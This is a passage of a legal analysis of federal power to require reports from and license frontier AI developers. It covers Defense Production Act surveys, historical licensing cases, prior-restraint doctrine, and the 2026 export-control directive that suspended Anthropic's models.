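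Before officials begin an inquiry under Section 705, they must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. They may not publish confidential business information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

A person who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is small for a company that has spent $56 million on computing for one training run, the figure assumed earlier for the compute tax. The prison term is likely to matter more to the executive who decides whether to file.

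President Obama passed this power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and the department gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls. The bureau regularly uses it to survey industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. The surveys cover companies' employment, suppliers, finances, production and research.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

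President Biden relied on this authority in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as by helping people without expertise make biological weapons. The companies had to report on their training, on who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

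The bureau began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. On September 11, a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposed making this a regular duty. As in Part B, the main thresholds were a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer whose logs showed 6 × 10^25 of these combined steps would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and had to report. It treated machines as a single cluster only if links faster than 300 gigabits per second joined them. Two buildings with 60,000 chips each, joined by a slower link, would therefore have stayed below the cluster threshold if each chip performed 10^15 operations per second. The same chips in one building would have exceeded it. Any run above 10^26 operations would still have triggered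 a report, wherever it took place.

It did not matter whether anyone sold the model. The bureau also defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions, so its rule could have applied to both the trading firm and the university.

Even at 40 percent of full speed, a cluster at the threshold could start and finish three runs of 10^26 operations, one after another, between quarterly reports. Each run would take about 29 days at that speed, or under twelve days at full speed.

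The bureau's notices would have dealt with this by covering runs planned for the following six months. Part B has no such requirement, so an office relying on it might learn about a model only after its release. The sponsors should copy the bureau's approach.

After a company gave notice, the bureau would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days, with shorter deadlines for corrections and follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

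The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and a proposed rule is not binding. The revocation canceled the instruction to collect the reports but did not repeal section 705. The bureau's authority to survey industries did not come from Biden's order.

### Whether Biden stretched the Act

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) argues that Biden's order went beyond the Act's text and history. Earlier presidents used the Act to increase the supply of physical things that were scarce or vital, such as minerals, pipelines and ventilators, but AI was not in short supply. Biden's order also cited discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with equipping the armed forces. Mehra would allow a narrower order that showed a clear link to national defense, addressed specific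 threats and met tangible defense needs.

But Mehra concedes that section 705 is broad and that Biden "plausibly derived" the reporting duty from it. This considerably weakens the historical argument, since most of Mehra's examples involve other parts of the Act, which let presidents direct orders or pay for production. Officials conducting an industry study do neither, and they may be trying to find out whether there is a shortage, so they cannot be required to prove one first.

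The passages about bias and lost jobs are also weak evidence, because they come from the order's opening statements of purpose. The reporting section concerned models that could threaten security or public health. The bureau explained in the Federal Register notice that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products. It wanted to know how many American companies could supply suitable models and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack, which are ordinary questions for a study of the industrial base.

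Mehra's criticism is stronger against some of the other questions. The bureau wanted results from tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. It argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might misuse such models. That connection to defense is real but less direct, and asking for these results is closer to supervising a product's safety than to measuring what an industry can produce.

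The proposal also had no end date. The bureau called it an "ongoing assessment", but a company that had to file every quarter for as long as it trained large models might reasonably doubt that this was a study. Since the end of *Chevron* deference, a judge would decide independently whether the word "studies" covers such reporting. Mehra thinks the major questions doctrine might also apply, but the reporting burden is probably too small for that.

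The 2024 survey was therefore probably lawful. A standing duty to report operations, chips and locations is also defensible, particularly if the bureau sets an end date and renews the duty only after explaining what it still needs to know. A general safety-reporting requirement based on section 705 would be much more vulnerable in court.

Any new use of section 705 also depends on Congress extending it. Congress had set most of the Act's powers, including this one, to expire on September 30, 2025, so a president who wanted compute reports in December 2026 would need a later extension still in force. Congress has let the Act lapse before, in 1990, and the first President Bush had to imitate parts of it by executive order during the Gulf War, as Mehra recounts. If Congress enacted Part B without an expiry date, the duty to report would continue until Congress repealed it.

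## Licensing written into a statute

Part C of the example statute, which requires a license before release, is harder to defend than the reports in Part B. The national bank is a poor precedent for Part C because the bank was a tool for the government's own use, while the license requirement stops a private company from acting until an official gives permission.

Opponents could also call licensing a "great substantive and independent power", which Marshall said Congress may not infer.

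### A means or a power of its own

Marshall's limit applies only to implied powers, and Congress has express power to regulate the sale of a model across state lines. In the License Tax Cases (1867), the Supreme Court treated the liquor licenses as mere tax receipts, but it added that Congress may use licenses to regulate a trade over which it has power.

Barnett's objection remains, because an official who can refuse a license can ban the product. The Court considered a similar objection in Champion v. Ames (1903). Champion, who faced charges over a shipment of Paraguayan lottery tickets from Texas to California, argued that the power to regulate trade did not include the power to prohibit it. The Court ruled against him five to four, and later relied on the case in Darby to uphold the ban on shipping lumber. If Congress may ban every model above 10^26 operations from interstate trade, the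 commerce power should also let it ban only the models that fail a test.

Part C relies on an implied power when it applies to a release that is not commerce, or when officials must control an earlier step to make the rule work. On Reinstein's reading of McCulloch, the question is then whether the license serves a listed power or stands alone. A license that keeps unsafe models out of interstate trade would serve the commerce power, however important the models are, while a law requiring federal permission for anything an official considers dangerous would stand alone.

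### Ships

Congress began licensing private business soon after it chartered the bank. A 1793 law licensed ships in the coasting trade, which carried goods between American ports. New York gave Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton a monopoly on steamboats in its waters, and Aaron Ogden held rights under that monopoly to run boats between New York City and New Jersey. Thomas Gibbons ran two steamboats on the same route under federal licenses, and Ogden persuaded New York's courts to stop him. In Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), the Supreme Court ruled for Gibbons.

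Ogden argued that the federal license only certified that a boat was American. Marshall replied that a license means "permission, or authority", and that a separate enrollment already showed the boat's nationality. Congress had therefore used its commerce power to give Gibbons permission to trade between states, and New York could not take that permission away.

This is good authority for Part C on the listed power, but the license was very different. A customs officer had to issue one to any qualifying American ship once its owner had posted a bond and its master had sworn an oath. The officer could not refuse a license because he thought a steamboat was too dangerous. An unlicensed ship could still trade if it carried only American goods other than liquor and paid the higher fees that foreign ships owed. The nearest AI equivalent would be a certificate that the office had to give any developer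 that completed a checklist.

### Radio

A 1912 law required anyone operating a radio station to have a license from the Secretary of Commerce, but it did not clearly let the Secretary refuse one. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that Secretary Herbert Hoover had to license the Intercity Radio Company even though he had found no wavelength it could use without interfering with other stations. In 1926 another court held that he could not punish the Zenith company for broadcasting on a frequency and at times he had not approved. Hoover stopped trying to regulate the airwaves, and almost 200 new stations had started broadcasting by February 1927, when Congress passed a new law.

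Congress's power to regulate radio was not in dispute. Hoover lost because he had the power to grant licenses but no clear power to refuse them. The town of Cahaba had lost its case over liquor sellers for the same reason.

The Communications Act of 1934 let the FCC grant licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC used this power to refuse licenses to stations whose contracts with national networks gave the networks too much control, for example by barring a station from carrying another network's programs. The networks sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them five to two in NBC v. United States (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter held that the licensing system was a proper exercise of the commerce power, and that the FCC could do more than stop stations from interfering with each other.

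This is much closer to Part C. The official had real discretion, and a refusal kept a private business from operating. But Frankfurter's opinion depended on a shortage of frequencies. Two stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other, so someone has to choose between them, while two developers can release models on the same day without blocking each other. Frankfurter also relied on the shortage to reject the networks' free speech argument, and in Reno v. ACLU (1997) the Court refused to apply that reasoning to the internet.

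### Reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 relied mainly on government ownership. The government had paid for the atomic bomb, and the Act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. Private companies needed a license to make any device that used this material. The Commission could not license a particular use until a report on it had been before Congress for 90 days. Congress named the common defense and security as the Act's paramount aim, so the Act's constitutional basis was mostly Congress's defense powers.

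The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors with a license. The Commission could not issue one if it thought the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Congress explained the Act's constitutional basis in the opening sections. It found that processing and using nuclear material affected interstate and foreign commerce, and that a reactor accident could damage property in other states.

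The 1954 Act is the best precedent for Part C among the older licensing laws. A company had to wait for a safety decision before using something it had built with its own money, and Congress relied on both its commerce and defense powers. The Act also had a basis that an AI license would lack, because the government still owned the fuel and could set terms for anyone who used it. But Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964, and the licensing system continued.

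The Commission licensed reactors in two steps, starting with a construction permit and leaving the full safety decision until the reactor was ready to run. In 1961 the Supreme Court approved this approach by seven votes to two, in a case several unions had brought against a reactor near Detroit. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, warned that once a company had invested millions, the Commission would be under pressure to approve the reactor. Part C has the same weakness, because the office will know that a developer has already paid for the training run by the time it applies.

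A reactor also stays in one place, where an inspector can order the operators to shut it down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies. This strengthens the case for requiring permission before release rather than relying on penalties afterward. But researchers read and study a published model in a way that nobody reads or studies a reactor, so the reactor cases do not address free speech.

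### What the pending bills would require

Hashim and colleagues call Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act a "full-on licensing regime". Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, not government staff, would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organizations and would let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

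The commerce power supports MONITOR's approval rule as easily as it supports Part C. The SAFE draft may work much like a license in practice, because a slow evaluator could hold a model back without a formal refusal.

Licensing the auditors is even simpler, since they sell a professional service. The July text of the U.S. House bill applies only to auditing organizations "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers. It could lose its license if models it had verified proved too risky.

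That text repeats the commerce connection in almost every important definition. A foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and to deploy a model means to make it available there to a third party. The bill's heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The university's model for predicting river levels would not count as a foundation model because it does only one kind of task. The trading firm's model could count if it is general enough, because using a model to trade across state lines is using it in commerce.

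**Evaluators inside companies.** Federal inspectors already work inside slaughterhouses and nuclear power plants, so the commerce power is not the main difficulty, but the Fourth Amendment may be. AI is not among the four industries that the Court named in *Patel* as open to surprise inspections, and evaluators who work in a company's offices every day would see far more than the hotel registers at issue in that case. The companies might also claim that the government had taken their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court required compensation for a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that health and safety inspections generally would not count as takings, and that the government may require access as a condition of a permit. SAFE would be easier to defend in court if its sponsors limited evaluators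 to work related to testing and let companies ask a judge to review other demands.

**Internal use.** Rules on internal deployment need a longer argument because the company isn't releasing anything. If a company uses its best model to build the next one it will sell, *Darby* is a good precedent, because the wage rules in that case covered workers making goods for interstate sale. The trading firm sells no models, so the government would have to rely on *Wickard* and *Raich*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July FRONTIER bill would also have reached internal use, by letting the Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model inside the company. An emergency order is easier to defend than a standing license for internal use because officials must first find a danger.

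SAFE's most unusual clause would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, make companies set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The wheat allotment in Filburn, which capped how much a farmer could grow, is a close precedent for a limit on inputs. On the same theory, Congress could cap the computing power a company uses for training. The human oversight rule resembles the 1954 Act's requirement that licensed operators run a reactor's controls.

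A limit on the growth of capabilities is harder to defend. Regulators can measure acres and operations, but a company may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. The provision would also govern research long before there is anything to sell, and it would probably fail under Justice Thomas's definition of commerce. Even under current law, it may give CAISI too much discretion, because decisions that affect the whole economy call for more guidance from Congress. SAFE's sponsors could tie the limits to a specific danger, for example by letting CAISI slow development only when companies cannot test new models as quickly as they produce them. The major questions doctrine would be less of a problem, since the provision grants the power expressly.

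SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Selling a product is an economic activity, unlike the violence in *Morrison*. If an agent that a company rents to customers breaks into a hospital's network, the lawsuit concerns a commercial service, so the commerce power should support this liability.

### How the sponsors explain their power

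Judge Hendrix's ruling on gun registration gives Congress a reason to state which power it is using. The July FRONTIER text goes straight from its title to its definitions, without findings about commerce or defense. The sponsors came closest to a commerce argument in their summary, which promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill weakens that argument because it leaves stronger state laws in force.

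SAFE's sponsors have the same difficulty, since Representative Sara Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". In her office's announcement, she warned of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Congress has listed powers over defense and commerce, but none over public safety as such. The sponsors could turn her concerns into findings like those of 1954, such as that a model released in one state can damage computer systems in all the others within hours.

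Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would postpone the decision on licensing. Officials would test advanced systems and then write an oversight plan that recommends, among other things, licensing requirements based on the results. Congress could rely on this record if it later chose to require licenses, but models would keep reaching the public in the meantime.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

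Licensing carries a particular risk under the First Amendment because England once required printers to get official permission before they published. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that freedom of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". American courts call a requirement to get permission before speaking a prior restraint and presume that it is unconstitutional, even where the government could punish the speaker afterward.

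The encryption cases of the 1990s are the nearest comparison. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption program. The government told him he needed an export license even to post the source code, the text that programmers write, where foreigners could read it. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules were a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for some decisions, and allowed no real court review.

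The ruling is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the full court never decided the case. The majority had also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed in a similar case that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a magazine publisher from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but thought the government could restrict it because of what it did when run.

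Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. They are billions of numbers, and nobody can learn much by reading them, so a judge could reasonably treat a file of weights as a machine delivered over the internet. But Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) struck down limits on selling records of which drugs doctors prescribed, and the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study a model and test claims about it, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do.

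A hosted chatbot raises the issue differently because its users receive words but not the weights. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The 2026 rulings in xAI's California and Minnesota lawsuits were based on other issues and do not settle the question.

Lowe v. SEC (1985) suggests that courts may treat these two kinds of release differently. After Christopher Lowe was convicted of offenses including stealing a client's money, the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked his registration as an investment adviser. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the agency sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the constitutional question. It read the law to exclude genuine publications that give every subscriber the same impersonal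 advice. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have held that the government may license people who advise individual clients but may not require a license to publish.

A company that posts weights for everyone looks more like the publisher in Lowe. A chatbot that answers one person's questions about their health or money looks more like an adviser, though the Court has since become less willing to treat professional advice as a separate kind of speech. As in Lowe, a court could avoid the constitutional question by reading a vaguely worded AI licensing law not to cover published weights, which would exempt the releases that are hardest to undo.

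### How a license could survive

Whether the license survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on whether a court treats it as a rule about content. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. It found that Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users, not about what they posted.

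The government could defend a compute threshold in the same way, because a count of operations does not depend on the views expressed in a model's output. But the Court stressed that its decision was narrow, and TikTok's owner could have kept the app in the country by selling it. An American company that had trained its own model would have no such option under Part C and could only wait.

The grounds for refusal would matter as much as the threshold. An official who refuses to license a model because it broke into a test network is judging what the model does, but one who refuses because the model explains how to make a pathogen is arguably judging the information it gives. A refusal based on information could face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so a carefully written refusal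 could still survive, especially if the information is not already public.

In United States v. The Progressive (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on the 1954 Act and on the danger of nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. The case shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the stakes are high enough, but that the restraint achieves little once the information is out.

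The July FRONTIER bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That would be a risky ground for refusing to let someone publish weights, because an official would have to judge how valuable the publication is. The rule against prior restraints is meant to keep officials from making that kind of judgment.

A licensing law's procedures matter too. After Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, the Supreme Court held in Freedman v. Maryland (1965) that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban, and that the court must also rule promptly. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court did not require all of these safeguards for a content-neutral rule requiring permits for city park events of more than 50 people. But the rule still had to give officials clear standards and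 allow applicants to go to court.

An AI licensing rule would fail even the more lenient test if developers could not challenge a long delay in court. A bill modeled on the film case would give the office perhaps 60 days to decide and require the government to go to court to defend a refusal. If the bill also treated silence as approval, Congress could let the office ask a judge for more time when early tests showed a serious danger, which would make dangerous models less likely to be approved by default.

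## Export controls and voluntary review used in place of a licensing law

Congress has passed no law that requires a license to release an AI model, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is still pending. In 2026 the executive branch controlled two developers' releases anyway. Relying on an export law, it ordered Anthropic, which makes Claude, to get a license before any foreign national could use two of its newest models. It also asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to delay the general release of a model, and OpenAI agreed.

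### A window that developers may decline

President Trump nearly signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in May. Ferren and Nguyen write in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that he pulled that version because its 90-day review period might have hurt American companies competing with China. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, allows a review of up to 30 days.

Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model counts, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the trusted partners who will get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days of government access come before the release to those partners, so a developer that planned to send them a model on September 1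 could give the government access on August 2. The order sets no waiting period before a public release.

Participation is voluntary, and the order does not cover what happens if officials still have doubts on the thirtieth day. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concluded that the developer could apparently go ahead with the release, though it might fear legal and financial retaliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government's standards institute access to major new models before release.

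Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory license for new models, but it limits only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give agencies, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Officials therefore kept any licensing powers they already had under other statutes, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one ten days later.

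### The letter of June 12

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before sending its Mythos or Fable models to any other country or giving any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organizations could use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got Fable to find software flaws.

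The letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to one narrow jailbreak being treated as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

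Export lawyers call a document like this an "is informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never before used one against every foreign national.

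### How the Export Control Reform Act works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control exports of "items" (commodities, software and technology). The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a license usually depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. The department can also require a license for an unlisted item by sending the exporter an "is-informed" letter.

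The Act's definition of "export" in the U.S. Code (2021) covers shipping something abroad and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. If a Texas chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to India. Showing it to a colleague with a green card is not an export, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

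According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Act, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. The section lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that a license is required, which closely matches how an is-informed letter works.

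But the U.S. Code allows these controls only on technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process led by the president, with a period for public comment. The Secretary must also consider which countries face export restrictions and how buyers might use the technology, but Lutnick's letter treated Canada and China alike.

On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the is-informed letter had needed no interagency review. He said such letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

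That does not settle the matter, because the process in section 4817 decides which technologies the section covers, and the review of license applications comes later. Kessler has a better argument under another provision of the Act, which the House members also mentioned. That provision lets the bureau notify individual exporters that they need a license without first identifying an emerging technology.

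Lutnick's other ground was a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of such a risk some factual basis. Those abilities would support requiring a license for sales that might reach those services, but they give much less support for requiring one before a software developer in Canada can ask Fable to check some code.

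### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds also depend on the idea that a person who uses a model receives an export. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back. The weights stay on servers Anthropic controls.

The bureau had long treated this kind of use as not covered by the law. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on that advice, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release of technology.

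In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bureau's own opinions are better evidence, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. Under Loper Bright, a judge would decide independently what "export" means, and an agency that has changed its reading after 17 years is not well placed to persuade the judge.

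The government has two possible replies. One is that use could in time give away some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard essay points out that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a release of the technology.

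The other reply is more promising. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might themselves be technology, which the Act defines as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Working code that breaks into a power company's network could meet that definition if the law already controls tools of that kind. The user plainly receives the answer, so this reading avoids the problem about release.

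This reading would justify requiring a license for certain answers, but most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic could not filter out the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

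The department's regulations exclude published software, which creates a further difficulty for its theory about Fable. There was an export only if using Fable amounts to receiving its technology. But in that case Anthropic had already given the technology to a vast number of people, and it begins to look published. The department could answer that software is published only if recipients can pass it on without limits, and that Anthropic never distributed Fable that way. Mythos 5 does not raise the problem, because few people had access to it.

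### Whether an export law can govern a release at home

Congress's power over foreign commerce plainly lets it license exports, so defending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not require McCulloch. It is less clear what authority Congress granted in the Act.

The Act gives the department no general power over sales within the United States. It defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country, so the phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter does not cover domestic sales. The Act lets the president control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, wherever they do it. Officials could use that power to stop a company from helping a particular Chinese unit, but it does not cover a subscription sold in Ohio.

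The letter ended domestic access only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that checked passports, as banks do, could have kept both models running for Americans, so the same letter would have had little domestic effect on it. An export control can therefore substitute for Part C of the example statute, which requires a license before any release, only when a company does not know its customers' nationalities.

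Export rules often impose burdens at home, and a court would normally treat those burdens as incidental. It would be different if officials had chosen the foreign-user ban *because* it would shut the models down for everyone, and some evidence suggests they did. By Sacks's account, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and turned to export controls when the company refused. He complained that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model" ahead of safety, which is a complaint about a domestic product.

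In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because his stated reason was contrived. But the Court reviewed that decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Congress has exempted export controls from most of that Act, so a challenger would have trouble making the same argument against an export control.

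### How the license requirement ended

On June 26 Lutnick told Anthropic that trusted partners named in an annex could now use Mythos 5 without a license, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that the company had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases".

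Four days later he withdrew the June 12 controls completely. The company began restoring Fable on July 1, with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that some routine coding tasks would temporarily go to an older model, and that Anthropic promised the government access to models before their release.

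According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable *and future models*. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

A license under Part C could carry similar conditions, but Congress would have written the standards for them, and an applicant could ask a court to enforce those standards. Anthropic negotiated privately while its newest products were offline, and the commitments applied to models that the June 12 letter had not covered.

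### OpenAI, the August framework and the September accord

OpenAI never received a letter, as far as is publicly known. On June 26, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had planned an open launch. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

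No statute required OpenAI to ask, and officials didn't need one to make their request. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on June 26, the government would have had to find a law that the release broke. The most likely one was the export law it had just used against Anthropic.

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Its known legal basis is the June order, which authorizes only a voluntary program. The framework was still secret on October 13, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer that is not allowed to quote a rule can hardly show that officials have misapplied it, and the developer's customers cannot see the rule at all.

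On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six large companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors, and the White House's SI (super intelligence) Force has a December 31 deadline for those auditors.

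On that account, the accord and the auditor deadline rest on the companies' agreement, which requires no statute. A president may also organize advisers and direct agencies by order. But neither an order nor an accord can create a penalty for a company that has no auditor on January 1. The closest substitute may be the Federal Trade Commission's power to sue businesses that deceive their customers, which could apply if a company advertised its promise and then broke it.

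### Licensing without Congress

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October piece in Lawfare, thinks these steps amount to a licensing system. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. Conner objects mainly that they do so in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. A president could give a favored political party early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested.

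Rozenshtein is more cautious. He called the legal authority for the June 12 letter "plausible", but thought Congress should set standards and a process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. The Brennan Center argued that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test and perhaps license models. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

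The administration's defenders can point to the text of the 2018 Act, which lets the Secretary impose a license by letter. Congress allowed this because ordinary rulemaking takes months, and a hacking tool could do damage in a day. Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

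That defense works for exports because Congress granted a licensing power over them, though that power may not cover remote use. The defense does not extend to a release to Americans, for which the administration would have to rely on consent because a mandatory order would face objections under Youngstown and the major questions doctrine.

The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Ferren expects them to join the testing program "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". A company that accepts a review because it fears a stricter statute has still consented, since officials may lawfully try to persuade Congress to pass one. Consent is harder to judge when an agency threatens to use power it already has.

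### When pressure makes consent involuntary

The leading case is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. It could not ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their "cooperation", and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them eight to one. It treated the notices as a system of censorship because people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

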